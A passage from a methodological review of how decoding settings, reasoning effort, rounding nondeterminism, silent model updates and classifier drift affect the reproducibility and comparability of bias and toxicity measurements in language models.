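Users can no longer set the temperature for several recent commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted either temperature or top-p but not both, according to an earlier Anthropic migration guide. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, Anthropic's API returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The same rule applies to Claude Sonnet 5 and to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, 2026. Anthropic recommends using the prompt to guide the model's behavior instead.

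OpenAI has similar restrictions. In *GPT-5 models*, a discussion on the company's forum, a developer who set the temperature to 0.2 quotes the resulting error message, which says that only the default of 1 is supported. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, lists temperature and top-p among the settings that the reasoning models do not support. Arcuschin and colleagues used OpenAI reasoning models for parts of their analysis and note that the o-series and GPT-5 series accept only temperature 1.

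That description is too broad for some later versions. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, includes a user's table in which GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", the default. A paper that says GPT-5 rejects temperature should therefore name the version and reasoning effort.

When an interface allows only one value, that is a sufficient reason for using it. Fixed sampling also prevents two teams that test the same model from getting different results by choosing different temperatures. The teams can describe the service that customers receive, but they cannot run a sweep to find out whether the gap would persist at other settings. They may not be able to calculate this from the model's probabilities either, because Microsoft lists those as unsupported too. The provider may also truncate the distribution in ways that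 outsiders cannot see, so a temperature of 1 does not guarantee samples from the model's full distribution.

Researchers who get an error message at least know that their setting had no effect. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error. Researchers could therefore honestly report a temperature of 0.2 that was never applied. They could also run a temperature sweep and conclude that temperature has no effect on the gap, when they had in fact tested the same setting every time.

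### Reasoning effort

As temperature disappears from these interfaces, reasoning effort has become one of the main settings researchers can still change. Anthropic describes its version as a control over how many tokens Claude uses in a response. Reasoning effort affects how much the model writes before its answer, and the answer depends on that text. Studies should therefore report and justify it for the same reason as temperature, although it is not strictly a decoding setting because it does not determine how the software picks each token.

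Some evidence suggests that reasoning changes measured bias. Debevc and colleagues found that models' political positions shifted systematically when the models wrote a free-text answer before choosing an option. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 percentage points on a set of résumés where Karvonen and Marks had found 6 to 12, and saw these smaller effects as consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that written reasoning reduces bias. Part of the difference may arise because Arcuschin and colleagues counted only biases that the models did not mention. Neither comparison varied the effort level.

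"Default effort" is as ambiguous as "default temperature". Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives the default as high for Opus 5 but medium for Opus 5.5. Anthropic also changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so the same label means different things for the two models. A request that does not mention reasoning runs without it on Opus 4.8 but with it on Opus 5.

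OpenAI's options have also changed. OpenAI lists four effort levels for the original GPT-5, from minimal to high. Its current interface has seven, from none to max, though not every model supports all of them. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that GPT-5.6 added the max level in July 2026, along with a "Pro mode" and an option for persisted reasoning. A paper that tests such a model should state which of these settings it used.

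Until June 22, 2026, the intermediary OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, although a separate "verbosity" setting did change the effort. Studies that ran these models through OpenRouter before then may report effort levels that never took effect.

An effort setting can be justified in the same ways as a temperature, but a sweep is much cheaper. Claude Opus 5 has five effort levels with reasoning on, and reasoning can be turned off at the lowest three, so a full sweep has eight conditions. If that is still too expensive, the default suits a claim about typical use, and the highest level suits a claim about what the model does when cost is no concern.

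*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of basic disclosure from outside fairness research. It reports testing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on biology questions at high effort with a budget of 24,000 tokens. These details are useful, but each company defines "high" for itself, so the two models may not have reasoned equally long.

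The token limit needs its own justification because, on Claude Opus 5, it covers both the reasoning and the visible answer. If the limit is 1,000 tokens and a model uses 600 to reason about prompts that mention one group but 900 for prompts that mention another, it has 400 tokens left for answers about the first group and 100 for answers about the second. Any metric that depends on length could then show a gap caused by the limit. Researchers can detect this by reporting, for each group, the average number of reasoning tokens and the share of answers that hit the limit.

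## Reproducibility: what a second team needs to obtain the same result

Even if a team reports and justifies every decoding setting, a second team that follows the report may get a different number. The difference may be due to chance, or to a provider changing its language model or a company retraining its toxicity classifier. How much the difference matters depends on what "the same result" means.

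### Three meanings of "the same result"

A second team may want to regenerate exactly the same texts, obtain the same score within sampling error, or reach the same conclusion. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar division from Cohen and colleagues (2018), who distinguish between reproducing values, findings and conclusions.

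| Aim | What the second team needs |
|---|---|
| Same texts | The same model weights and exact prompts, every decoding setting, the seed, the software version, the numerical precision, the hardware and the batch size |
| Same score within sampling error | The same model version, prompts and scorer, every decoding setting except the seed, and the number of samples |
| Same conclusion | The settings and sample counts, to tell chance from real disagreement; the prompts or the model may differ if the conclusion is meant to cover others |

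A second team needs the temperature to reproduce the score, and both the temperature and the seed to regenerate the texts. Identical texts are mainly useful for finding bugs. For most fairness claims, the score and the conclusion matter more, and both depend on how much the result can vary by chance alone.

### How far apart two correct results can be

Suppose a model writes negative text about group A 30% of the time and about group B 25% of the time. If each team scores *n* independent texts per group, the 95% margin of error on the 5-point gap is

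$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{n} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

The margin of error on the gap between groups is about 3.9 points with 1,000 texts per group and 8.7 points with 200. The second team's gap has its own error, so the margin on the difference between the two teams' gaps is √2 times as large.

| Texts per group | Margin on one team's gap | Margin on the difference between two teams | Chance that a team finds a significant gap |
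|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7 points | 12.4 points | 20% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 1.7 | 2.5 | Over 99% |

With 1,000 texts per group, one team could measure a gap of 5 points and another a gap of zero without either making a mistake. With 200 texts per group, four out of five teams would fail to find a significant gap, even though the gap is real. Readers therefore need to know how many texts were sampled per group to judge whether a replication has failed.

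### Many texts from few prompts

The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but texts from one prompt are not independent evidence about a group, because they share that prompt's peculiarities. If "was known for" tends to lead to mentions of crime and "worked as" does not, another hundred continuations of "was known for" add information about that template but little about how the model treats the group in general.

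Suppose the share of negative texts varies from template to template with a standard deviation of 15 points, separately for each group. The margin on the same 5-point gap then depends mostly on the number of templates:

| Templates per group | Texts per template | Texts per group | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 13.7 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5.6 |
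| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.9 |

Generating ten times as many texts from the same ten templates barely narrows the wider margin, which applies to claims about prompts of this kind in general and to a second team that writes its own templates. If the second team reuses the same ten templates, the only randomness is in the continuations, and the margin is about 3.7 points.

Matched templates reduce the problem, because a template that draws negative text about one group often does so about the other. The simplest way to take account of this is to compute the margin by prompt. The researcher calculates the gap for each template and treats those gaps as the data. If ten gaps have a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin is 2.26 × 8/√10, or 5.7 points. (The multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96 because ten values give only a rough estimate of their own spread.)

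A bias audit's result can depend heavily on which prompt templates it uses. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) put 200 statements about stereotypes to eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, using hundreds of templates. They simulated smaller audits with 200 responses per model and compared the results with the average over 360 templates. Audits that used a single template differed from that average by a mean of 10.6 points, compared with 1.9 points for audits that drew their responses at random from all the templates and statements. The templates differed in task, assigned role and tone as well as wording, so the error from paraphrases alone would be smaller.

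In the extreme case, where greedy decoding gives the same text every time, running ten templates 100 times each produces 1,000 texts but only ten different ones. A researcher who enters *n* = 1,000 in the margin-of-error formula gets 3.9 points, but the margin for ten texts per group is about 39 points.

Vladimirova and colleagues tested the effect of the seed by regenerating the texts with five different seeds and the same prompts, one paraphrase from each of their four prompt families. The stereotype rate of the worst-affected group ranged from 0.094 to 0.125. They conclude that the seed alone can change a judgement near a threshold.

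The design implies 32 texts per group for each seed, from four prompt families, four occupations and two decoding settings. Rates of 0.094 and 0.125 therefore correspond to three and four flagged texts, so the whole range comes from one text. Larger differences between seeds would not be surprising, because a rate of 10% in 32 independent texts has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The audit's verdict did not change, because both rates exceed the example threshold of 5%. But one flagged text gives a rate of 3.1% and two give 6.3%, so a model with fewer flagged texts could pass or fail because of a single text.

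### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

Greedy decoding can in practice produce different texts from the same prompt, but researchers often treat it as exactly repeatable. For example, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that grade code, set the temperature to 0 and ran the open models only once "due to their deterministic behavior".

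The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such operations for each token.

The order of additions changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order depends partly on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. The same batch would give the same output every time, but a user cannot control who else is sending requests. If two tokens are almost tied, a small rounding difference can change which one is selected, and every later token then follows from a different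 text.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the standard operations with versions whose order of additions does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

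Hardware also affects reproducibility. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four models run with greedy decoding in 12 configurations that differed in the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points, for AIME'24 (30 math problems) and MATH500 (500 math problems). The 16-bit format is the common bfloat16, which keeps two to three significant digits, while the 32-bit format keeps about seven.

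| Model | AIME'24, 16-bit | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives small differences more chances to change the text. The variation is also much larger on AIME'24, the short test. These are math scores, not gaps between groups, but a fairness test that uses greedy decoding on ten templates is even shorter than AIME'24.

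In a bias test, Gan and colleagues asked each of eight models about 40 statements three times, with identical prompts at temperature 0. In 20 of the 320 cases (6.3%), the model did not give the same answer all three times. The answer varied across three equivalent wordings of the question in 10.5% of cases. Without the repeated calls, a researcher might have attributed to wording variation that also occurs with identical prompts. The bias score varies less than the individual answers because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in an average.

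A fixed seed doesn't solve the problem either. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random draws, not the rounding. In the five-word example from the first section, "teacher" covers the range from 0.40 to 0.70, so a random draw of 0.699 selects "teacher". If rounding moves the upper end to 0.698, the same draw selects "lawyer".

Teams that run a model themselves can now get exact repeats. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models. The mode is 34% slower on average. It accepts a seed for each request, so it also works above temperature 0. The second team may still need the same type of GPU and software versions, because these can also change the rounding.

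Users of a hosted model usually have no such option. The provider may send successive requests to different GPUs, and *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that none of the providers it examined disclose the routing in their responses. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes greedy output that differs depending on whether the server handles a prompt alone or in a batch.

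Rounding errors affect the score much less than the individual texts, provided the team samples many texts. In two runs by Yuan and colleagues, the probability of the word "know" was 49.75% and 46.64%. Greedy decoding chose a different word in the second run because "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. Under sampling, the shift would change the chosen word in only a few percent of draws, and there is no reason to expect rounding errors at different tokens to favor one group. Yuan and colleagues recommend several random runs with error bars, or 32-bit precision for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

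### Hosted models that change without notice

Rounding makes a score fluctuate around a stable value, but an update to the model can change the value itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in 189 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one company. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the next token. Because these probabilities fluctuate, the researchers tested whether their averages had shifted.

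The researchers found 36 likely changes at six of the ten companies, at rates of 0.8 to 2.2 per endpoint per year. If an endpoint changes at random about once a year on average, a team that repeats a study a year later has a 63% chance of testing an endpoint that has changed. Many of these changes may be too small to affect a fairness score, because the method can detect a single step of additional training. It covers only endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter.

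The outputs of an open-weight model can also change when another company runs it. The published weights stay the same, but the host can lower the numerical precision to save money or switch to different software. A team can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model itself.

A dated version name is the best protection against changes to a commercial model. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers in their sample offer versioned names, but only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. A paper that reports "deepseek-chat, temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95" therefore does not identify a model unless it also gives the date the model was queried.

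Even with a dated model name, a second team must trust that the developer is serving the model it evaluated. None of the nine developers published information that would let an outsider verify this. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that temperature 0 or a seed doesn't guarantee repeatability, since neither prevents the developer from changing the model version.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to detect whether a model has changed without using its output probabilities. The method searches for inputs where a tiny change in the model noticeably alters the answers, then submits them again later and compares the answers. It worked across 131 endpoints from 34 providers. If a fairness paper published such inputs with the answers it received, a second team could check whether the model had changed before trying to explain a different score.

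### Scorers that change or close

The classifier can also change, and then even identical texts get different scores. Pozzobon and colleagues showed this by rescoring the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023 with Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Gehman and colleagues had used to score them before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The reported reduction is 49%, but these counts give 46%.) The number of sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

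They also rescored texts from HELM, a roughly six-month-old public benchmark that had tested 37 language models for toxicity. On its main toxicity metric, 13 models received new scores and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th to 23rd place even though its texts were the same. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of a toxicity-reduction method published only months earlier, from 33.2% to 23.6%.

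A second team that repeated one of these studies with the documented decoding settings would have measured less toxicity and might have attributed the difference to the language model. A classifier update could also change the measured gap between groups. If the classifier stopped overrating the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man", the measured gap between gay and straight people would shrink even though the language model's output had not changed.

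Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements once Perspective API shuts down. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that the company will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identified 241 papers that used or studied the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. The 2020 version was already unavailable, because Jigsaw retrained the service without letting researchers select an earlier version.

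Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive cannot be used to score a new model's output. For new work, they recommend open classifiers with clear version numbers, and they warn that OpenAI's moderation service could repeat the problem. OpenAI can change the model behind the service's name, "omni-moderation-latest".

They also mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 125 tokens of English, a limit its documentation omits. A team that raised the output length from 150 to 300 tokens would have added text that the classifier did not score.

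### Is it enough to release the texts?

Publishing the generated texts is a valuable addition to reporting the settings. Pozzobon and colleagues could measure the drift in Perspective API only because earlier teams had published their texts. With the texts, anyone can try a different classifier, compute the margin by prompt, cut each text to its first sentence or recalculate a worst-of-25 metric as a worst-of-10. When a provider retires a model, the texts may be the only remaining record of its behavior.

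But rescoring reuses the same sample. If the original team happened to draw texts that were unusually negative about one group, every later analysis of those texts will have the same skew. A second team can find out whether the gap arose by chance only by generating new texts, which requires the decoding settings.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model from 2026 has a smaller gap than GPT-2 had. The original study's texts supply the GPT-2 half of the comparison. To generate texts from the new model, the team has to choose a temperature, a top-p value and an output length, but it cannot tell from the old texts which ones the original study used. The team has the same problem if it adds prompts about a group that the original study left out.

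With enough texts and public weights, a second team could estimate some of the settings. It could compute the model's probability for every token and find the temperature that makes the texts most likely. If all of 100,000 sampled tokens were among the 40 most likely at their step, the original team probably used top-k 40. This is a lot of work to recover settings that the original paper could have reported in one line, and it is impossible for a commercial model whose probabilities are not available.

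Pozzobon and colleagues recommend releasing the texts, their scores, the code and the date of scoring. Vladimirova and colleagues come close to this in their Qwen experiment, for which they released the prompts, raw outputs and scoring code and reported the numerical precision, temperature, top-p, output limit and seeds. They left the other decoding parameters at the library's defaults, so a second team whose software ignores the model's configuration file could sample from a different distribution. Comparing the new texts with the released ones could reveal the mismatch.

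## Comparability: what goes wrong when studies used different settings

Two published results can be reproducible and still not be comparable. If one team tests a model at temperature 0.5 and another tests a different model at temperature 1, anyone can reproduce both results by following the papers. But the difference between the results reflects the temperatures as well as the models, and repeating the studies will not separate their effects.

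The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Changing the decoding settings can change the gap between groups, even when the model, prompts and classifier stay the same.
2. Published studies use different settings, and some do not report theirs.
3. A difference between two published gaps may therefore come from the settings, so readers cannot attribute it to the models or to a debiasing method without further evidence.

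If *G*(*m*, *d*) is the gap for model *m* under settings *d*, the difference between two published gaps has two parts:

$$G(m_1,d_1) - G(m_2,d_2) = \big[G(m_1,d_1) - G(m_2,d_1)\big] + \big[G(m_2,d_1) - G(m_2,d_2)\big]$$

When two papers each test one model and use different settings, the difference between their results is the sum of two effects. One is the difference between the models at the same settings, which is what readers want to know, and the other is the effect of the settings on one model. The two papers' results give only the sum.

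### A smaller gap without any debiasing

The problem is clearest when both papers test the same model, because the first bracket is then zero. In the temperature test by Dhamala and colleagues described earlier, the gap between men and women in GPT-2's rate of negative regard fell from 11.0 points to 4.8, because the rate rose from 15.6% to 28.1% for women but only from 26.6% to 32.9% for men.

If one paper reported the 11.0-point gap for GPT-2 and a later paper reported the 4.8-point gap for a "debiased" GPT-2 at a higher temperature, a reader would conclude that the debiasing method had cut the gap by 56%, even if it had no effect. The reader could also miss that the model describes both groups more negatively, with average negative regard up from 21.1% to 30.5%. The gap would also be 4.8 points if a method left women at 15.6% and lowered men to 20.4%.

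More careful replication would not expose the mistake. With 1,000 texts per group, the margins of error are about 3.5 points on the first gap and 4.0 on the second. The 6.2-point drop is larger than its margin of 5.4, so a second team could confirm both gaps and find a significant difference between them. If the levels were published, readers could see that negative regard had risen, but not whether the method or the temperature had raised it.

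### Ranking models from separate papers

Comparing models tested with different decoding settings can also reverse their ranking. In the 2021 comparison by Sheng and colleagues, GPT-2's gap in negative regard between gay and straight people was 35 points with top-k sampling and 22 with top-p, while XLNet's was 29 and 17. GPT-2 had the larger gap under both methods, but XLNet would appear to have the larger gap if it were tested with top-k and GPT-2 with top-p.

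If one paper had tested GPT-2 with top-p and another XLNet with top-k, readers would have seen 22 points for GPT-2 and 29 for XLNet, and concluded that XLNet was more biased. In the equation above, the difference of −7 points is the sum of +5 from the models and −12 from the settings.

Settings can also differ within a single study. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) ranks 45 models by their resistance to cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement rather than prejudice against groups. The researchers ran 20 models at several temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, another 24 only at 0.2, and one at 1.0, the lowest that model supported. They report these settings clearly, but neighbouring models in the ranking may differ in temperature as well as in bias, and collecting almost 2.9 million responses does not remove that difference.

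### Comparing a mitigation with its baselines

A mitigation study usually compares its method with baselines, which are the untreated model and often some rival methods. The comparison is fair if all of them use the same decoding settings and the researchers tune the rivals as carefully as their own method.

Three papers that tested PPLM on non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* show how much a baseline's results can vary between studies. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to steer a model as it generates text. The percentages are the shares of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

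| Paper | Without PPLM | With PPLM | Model steered by PPLM | PPLM texts per prompt | Truncation for PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, 2020 | 48% | 17% | A larger GPT-2 than the untreated one | 10 | Top-k 10 |
| *DExperts*, 2021 | 52.0% | 51.8% | GPT-2 Large | 25 | Top-p 0.9 |
| *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021 | 44% | 25% | The team's own 1.4-billion-parameter model | 25 | Top-p 0.9 |

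PPLM looks excellent in the first paper, useless in the second and fairly good in the third. The number of texts per prompt cannot fully explain this, because drawing 25 texts instead of 10 would have raised the first paper's 17% to at most about 37%, still below the second paper's 51.8%. The rest of the gap could come from the truncation rule, the model, the tuning of PPLM or changes in Perspective API. The last two papers used the same top-p, number of texts and 20-token limit, so those settings cannot explain the difference between 51.8% and 25%. A fair comparison therefore requires more than matching decoding settings.

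**DExperts.** Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, proposed a method that combines three models. The base model is GPT-2 Large. An "expert" is a version of GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" is one trained further on toxic comments. At each step, the software adjusts the base model's raw scores *z*:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the expert and anti-expert scores, and *α* sets the strength of the adjustment. At *α* = 2, a word whose expert score is one point below its anti-expert score loses two points, which divides its weight by about 7.4 before the probabilities are rescaled.

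The DExperts paper documents its main settings well. Every method used top-p 0.9, temperature 1, at most 20 tokens and 25 texts per prompt, but two differences remain. GeDi, the strongest competing method, had a repetition penalty of 1.2, while PPLM had none. The DExperts software also applies top-p to the base model's probabilities before the experts adjust them, so a word that top-p excludes cannot be generated even if the expert gives it a high probability. Top-p 0.9 therefore restricts a different distribution in DExperts than in a model that has only been trained further.

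Liu and colleagues tuned the methods less evenly. They chose *α* = 2 for DExperts after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency. For PPLM, they tried 20 combinations of two settings on only 20 prompts, because PPLM took about 25 seconds per text. They ran GeDi at its developers' recommended values. DExperts produced at least one toxic text for 12.8% of prompts, compared with 21.7% for GeDi, and human raters also picked it as less toxic more often than they picked its rivals. More tuning of GeDi might have narrowed the 9-point difference, but we can't tell from the paper by how much.

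In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared versions of their own model, all sampled with top-p 0.9. They removed toxic documents from the training data, filtered the model's output, applied PPLM, or combined these methods. The comparisons are mostly sound, but output filtering involved generating up to four texts for each one kept, so its "25 texts per prompt" could have been selected from as many as 100.

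They also copied the results for GPT-2 and PPLM from Gehman and colleagues and measured their main improvements against them. The best combination reduced the chance of toxic output 6-fold on toxic prompts and 17-fold on non-toxic ones. But the copied PPLM results came from a different model, with top-k 10 and only 10 texts per prompt. In this case, the mismatch made the improvements look smaller. Compared with PPLM on the team's own model, the reductions would have been about 10-fold and 25-fold. The 17-fold and 25-fold figures are also imprecise because they divide by a rate that the paper rounds to 1%.

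Welbl and colleagues then repeated the evaluation with up to 100 tokens, cutting off incomplete sentences. A fixed 20-token limit can cut a word in half and leave a fragment that looks like an insult. The change made two methods swap places on non-toxic prompts:

| Method | 20 tokens | Up to 100 tokens, complete sentences |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 25% | 22% |
| Mild filtering of the training data | 28% | 13% |

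This was the only clear swap in the ranking of the model's 12 versions. Akyürek and colleagues had doubted that a mitigation tested at one output length would work at others. Most of the ranking held here, but someone choosing between these two methods would have chosen differently depending on the output length.

A lower level or a better rank does not imply a smaller gap between groups. With the strictest filtering of the training data, the share of prompts that led to toxic text fell from 72% to 22% for tweets in African American English and from 59% to 14% for tweets in a variety closer to that of White Americans. The difference between the two groups fell from 13 percentage points to 8, but the ratio rose from 1.22 to 1.57. Because both versions of the model used the same settings, readers can attribute these changes to the filtering.

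*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) compares greedy decoding with three methods that reconsider each word. In the most effective one, GPT-4o-mini acts as a judge, critiques a biased word and prompts the generator for another. When GPT-4o-mini also generated the text, this method raised the average fairness score on open-ended prompts from 0.46 to about 0.64, where 1 is completely fair. The paper's hyperparameter list includes the number of candidates and revisions but not temperature or top-p.

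The greedy baseline makes this result hard to interpret. One prompt describes a new lead surgeon entering an operating room, where all the nurses look to someone. Greedy decoding continued with "him" and scored 0.30, while the revised text used "her" and scored 1.00. If the model gave "him" a probability of 55% and "her" 45%, greedy decoding would choose "him" every time, but sampling at temperature 1 would average about 0.62 without any debiasing. A baseline sampled this way would show how much of the gain came from the judge's criticism.

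The test also has only ten open-ended prompts, so changing one pronoun from "him" to "her" adds 0.07 to the average, and fewer than three such changes would account for the whole gain. The same model judges the words during writing and scores the final text, which Raheem acknowledges as a limitation. The study tests no rival methods from other papers, so it avoids the problem of unequal tuning but provides no evidence that its method is better than existing ones.

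**Running the rivals again.** Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, reviewed seven earlier debiasing papers. Three included both prompting and training methods among their baselines, and three scored the model's actual responses, but no paper did both. They therefore reran eight methods in one setup. (The four that did not score responses compared the probabilities of biased and unbiased text instead.)

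Even when the setup was the same, the best method depended on the test. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite a question before answering it raised the share of unbiased answers by 43 percentage points on short multiple-choice questions, more than any other method. On long conversations it added only 2 points, the least of the four prompting methods.

### Pooling studies in a review

Averaging many studies can reduce sampling error, but it does not remove differences caused by settings. If ten studies of GPT-2 each used 1,000 texts per group, five at the lower temperature in the example above and five at the higher one, a standard precision-weighted average would give a gap of about 8.3 points with a margin of 1.2. Despite the narrow margin, this average matches neither the 11.0-point gap at one temperature nor the 4.8-point gap at the other.

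If the five low-temperature studies were also the oldest, the review would show bias declining over time, even though every study tested the same model. A reviewer could detect the cause by comparing the gaps with the temperatures, but only if the papers reported the temperatures.

Vladimirova and colleagues argue that this is why fairness evidence does not accumulate. They add that when many settings are reasonable, researchers can choose ones that flatter a system, deliberately or not. In Dhamala and colleagues' audit of ten papers, the most common setting was a top-p of about 0.9, which appeared in three. Only one of those three, by Welbl and colleagues, compares groups, so a review restricted to that setting would have nothing to pool.

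Pooling changes in the gap within each study is safer than pooling the gaps. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), which tests whether giving a model a persona reduces bias, subtracts the gap under the model's default persona from the gap under each other persona, and reports a 95% interval for the difference based on 2,000 resamples of the scored texts. If each study compares personas this way under fixed settings, a difference in settings cannot be mistaken for an effect of the persona. The size of the effect may still depend on the settings, so a reviewer needs to know them before averaging across studies.

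### Rankings and large differences

Different decoding settings can change scores without changing a ranking. GPT-2 had a larger gap than XLNet under both top-k and top-p, and most of the detoxification methods kept their order when the output length changed. This is good evidence that a ranking at one shared setting can hold at another. It does not justify comparisons between papers that used different settings, because the researchers ran all the models or methods at the same setting each time.

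A direct test would run many models at several settings and count how many pairs swap places in the ranking. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has a suitable design because it tests eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, at temperature 0 and again at the temperatures their vendors recommend. The recommended temperatures can differ between models, so a third run at one shared temperature above zero would help explain any swaps.

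Some differences between models are too large for decoding to explain. In *SESGO* (2025), a test of stereotypes in Spanish, bias scores on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.033 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.573 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku (0.182) are 0.39 apart, so their order would probably hold across papers that used different settings. Gemini and GPT-4o mini (0.042) are only 0.009 apart, so a small change in scores from decoding could reverse their order.

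How large a difference between studies must be before their settings can't explain it depends on how far those settings can move the gap for the models in question. Raising top-p cut GPT-Neo's gap between Christians and atheists by 12.8 points, while Che and colleagues found that greedy decoding changed the share of female protagonists in Qwen's stories by only 3.1 points. Testing current models across a range of settings on the same metric would show how much their results can move.

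But a very large effect can have another explanation. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how hateful a sentence was with different groups inserted. When the ratings varied too much, a second prompt told the model to make them nearly equal. With GPT-3.5 on one dataset, the average variance between groups fell from more than 0.11 to about 0.0001 or less.

No plausible change in temperature would do that, but the prompt also told the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the ratings in turn. That pattern alone has a variance of 0.000067, which is close to most of the results after treatment. The improvement therefore shows mainly that the model followed the instruction.

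Ren and colleagues also tested three temperatures, but only for the treated system. With Llama on a second dataset, the treated system's variance rose from 0.00006 at temperature 0 to 0.0065 at 0.5. The untreated scores in the main experiment ranged from 0.010 to 0.040, so the treated system's advantage could be much smaller at 0.5. Testing the untreated system at the same temperatures would settle this.

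### Prompt choice and unequal effects

Prompts may matter more than decoding, as they did in the Qwen audit described earlier. In the GPT-3 test by Akyürek and colleagues, switching from BOLD to HONEST prompts also reversed which gender's texts Perspective API rated as more toxic, while changing the temperature and length did not. But with the Detoxify classifier, the settings made a large difference on HONEST.

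Two studies can easily use the same published prompt set. Their results can then differ because of decoding settings but not because of prompts, even where prompts have the larger effect. An experiment that tested every combination of several prompt sets and several settings, on several models, would show how much prompts and settings each affect the results and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

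The objection that a common setting may not treat models equally is harder to answer. *SESGO* found no single temperature that gave consistently better results across its six models. The problem is more extreme for LLaDA, the diffusion model that fills in blanks. At temperature 1, Qwen samples exactly from its own distribution, but Che and colleagues found Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters in 87% of LLaDA's outputs with one type of sampler. Comparing the two models at that temperature would be consistent but not very informative.

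Sometimes a study cannot use the same setting for every model. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models at temperature 0.7, but they could not have used that temperature with an OpenAI reasoning model that accepts only temperature 1.

Studies can compare models across a range of temperatures instead of at just one, as *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) did in older research on text quality. The paper compared ordinary language models with GANs, which are trained to write text that a second network cannot distinguish from human writing, and plotted quality against diversity as temperature varied. The ordinary models had the better trade-off on every metric studied.

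Fairness researchers could likewise compare gaps at equal diversity, which would also address the link between diversity and negative text. A comparison at each product's default settings would instead show what users of each product receive. If the ranking is the same at a common temperature, at equal diversity and at the defaults, the objection is no longer persuasive. If the ranking differs, a paper should state which comparison its claim is based on.

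### When a setting is unknown

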